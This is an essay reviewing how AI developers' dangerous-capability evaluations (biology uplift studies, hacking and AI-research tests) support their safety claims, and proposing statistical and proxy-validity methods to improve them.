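Stein-Perlman (2025) argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that companies publish scores and a verdict but rarely explain how the scores led to the verdict. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. It didn't explain what result would have led it to a different conclusion. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't consistently get people through the main bottlenecks, but it published results only from six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison.

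Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 but not to the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which it repeatedly described as less capable. As Stein-Perlman says, this comparison doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe. A relative assessment needs a reference model that was safe, because being weaker than a possibly dangerous model is little evidence of safety.

Anthropic also had direct evidence, but it was imprecise. Vaccaro and colleagues list the company's studies of how much its models helped people draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. The uplift was 2.5 for Opus 4 and 1.7 for Sonnet 4, a difference of 0.8. But two studies of the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, differed by 0.6, with the first finding 2.1 and the later one 1.5. Changes in the participants or the scoring may explain part of that 0.6, but with this much variation, the difference between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 is not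 a firm basis for treating them differently.

Stein-Perlman's other complaint was poor elicitation. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while METR had got 0.51 from the previous model. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts. The most extreme case was Meta, which had relied on its own hacking tests to rule out danger. They included the buffer overflow test on which Project Naptime raised performance from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepts that the model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, but Meta's tests were not good evidence of this.

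Finer measurement does not help with errors this large. If Meta's test had been divided into twenty skills, every score would still have been too low.

Some readers of the post partly defended the companies. One argued that very high bars were reasonable because the tests didn't require a model to remember a long project or learn as it went along. In this reader's view, those abilities account for much of the difference between benchmarks and useful work. If so, a model could beat experts on the tests without being dangerous. That reader still didn't see why Anthropic had treated one of its two models as dangerous but not the other. Another reader asked who decides what a good evaluation is.

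In the later laboratory trial, o3 and similar models gave novices no clear advantage, which lends some support to the first of these replies. OpenAI may therefore have been right about o3's effect on novices, but its published tests didn't show this. A company could answer much of the criticism with little effort by publishing, before it runs a test, the score that would change its decision and why it chose that score.

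### Checking that a proxy predicts the real task

A developer can choose such a score sensibly only if it knows how the proxy task relates to the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing every task with 18 numbers, for qualities such as the expertise and materials it requires, and using these to calculate how similar two tasks are. Researchers would measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to learn how similar a proxy must be to predict well. They could do this with harmless pairs, then apply the result to a dangerous task that nobody can test.

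In a worked example from Vaccaro and colleagues, the proxy task is to design a method for making a harmless protein, and the target task is to plan how to acquire dual-use biological materials. The tasks have a similarity of 0.78, which a formula converts into an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. The formula's numbers are only illustrative and need to be replaced with values based on real data, because they would give even a proxy with zero similarity a 68% chance of being valid. The example also sets a low standard for validity, a correlation of only 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target. A proxy could meet that standard while explaining as little as 6% of the variance in uplift on the target, about the same share of variance in chess skill that reasoning explains. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest that a proxy should explain more than 25% of the variance, which is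 a better minimum.

Ability profiles are another way to connect tests with real work. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) rate how much each benchmark question requires each of 18 capabilities, such as kinds of memory, and use a model's answers to estimate the level of demand at which it starts to fail. They compare the idea to the high jump, where knowing that an athlete can clear two metres predicts the next jump better than knowing that the athlete cleared 85% of past attempts at unknown heights. They profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees how important each capability was for their work.

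These profiles can't yet show whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the employees rated how important each capability is to a task, not the level the task requires. Suppose a task needs level 3 in both reasoning and visual inspection, and experts give reasoning 80% of the weight. A model at level 5 in reasoning and level 1 in inspection has a weighted score of 4.2. A second model, at level 4 in reasoning and level 3 in inspection, scores only 3.8, but it is the only one of the two that can do the task. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this limit and offer the scores as a way to choose which systems to try out. For a dangerous task, experts would have to estimate the minimum level for each capability, and testers would have to check all of them.

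The profile also has to include everything the task needs. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) recommends that researchers set out how an ability relates to narrower tasks and to other abilities before they write the tests. Otherwise they are likely to test the parts that are easy to find data for. Biology benchmarks had this problem when they covered knowledge well but not deciding what to do next in a laboratory.

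Testing all 91 of Fang and colleagues' subskills would take a lot of work. Six of the 14 domains that contain them appeared in fewer than 2% of the papers the team examined, so testers would have to build many of the tests from scratch. The subskills are also general, such as parts of memory and reasoning, so a developer would need further tests for particular dangers.

Running more tests also produces more false alarms. If a harmless model takes 91 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 99% chance of failing at least one. The standard correction keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% by requiring much stronger evidence before each test raises an alarm. But a test that would have detected a real danger 95% of the time would then detect it only about 56% of the time. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues advise against strict corrections and want researchers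 to publish both corrected and uncorrected results. When a model fails a single test, testers could also repeat that test with new questions, which would clear most harmless models with little extra work.

Developers could spend less by using broad scores for every model and saving the detailed tests for a few. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, with separate sets of benchmarks for biology and hacking. Developers would run human trials when the predicted uplift passed a set level, and as occasional spot checks. Too few uplift studies have been published so far to fit such a formula well, and most used different tasks. Even with a good formula, the spot checks would be essential, because developers that tested only the models it flagged would never learn how often it was wrong about the rest.
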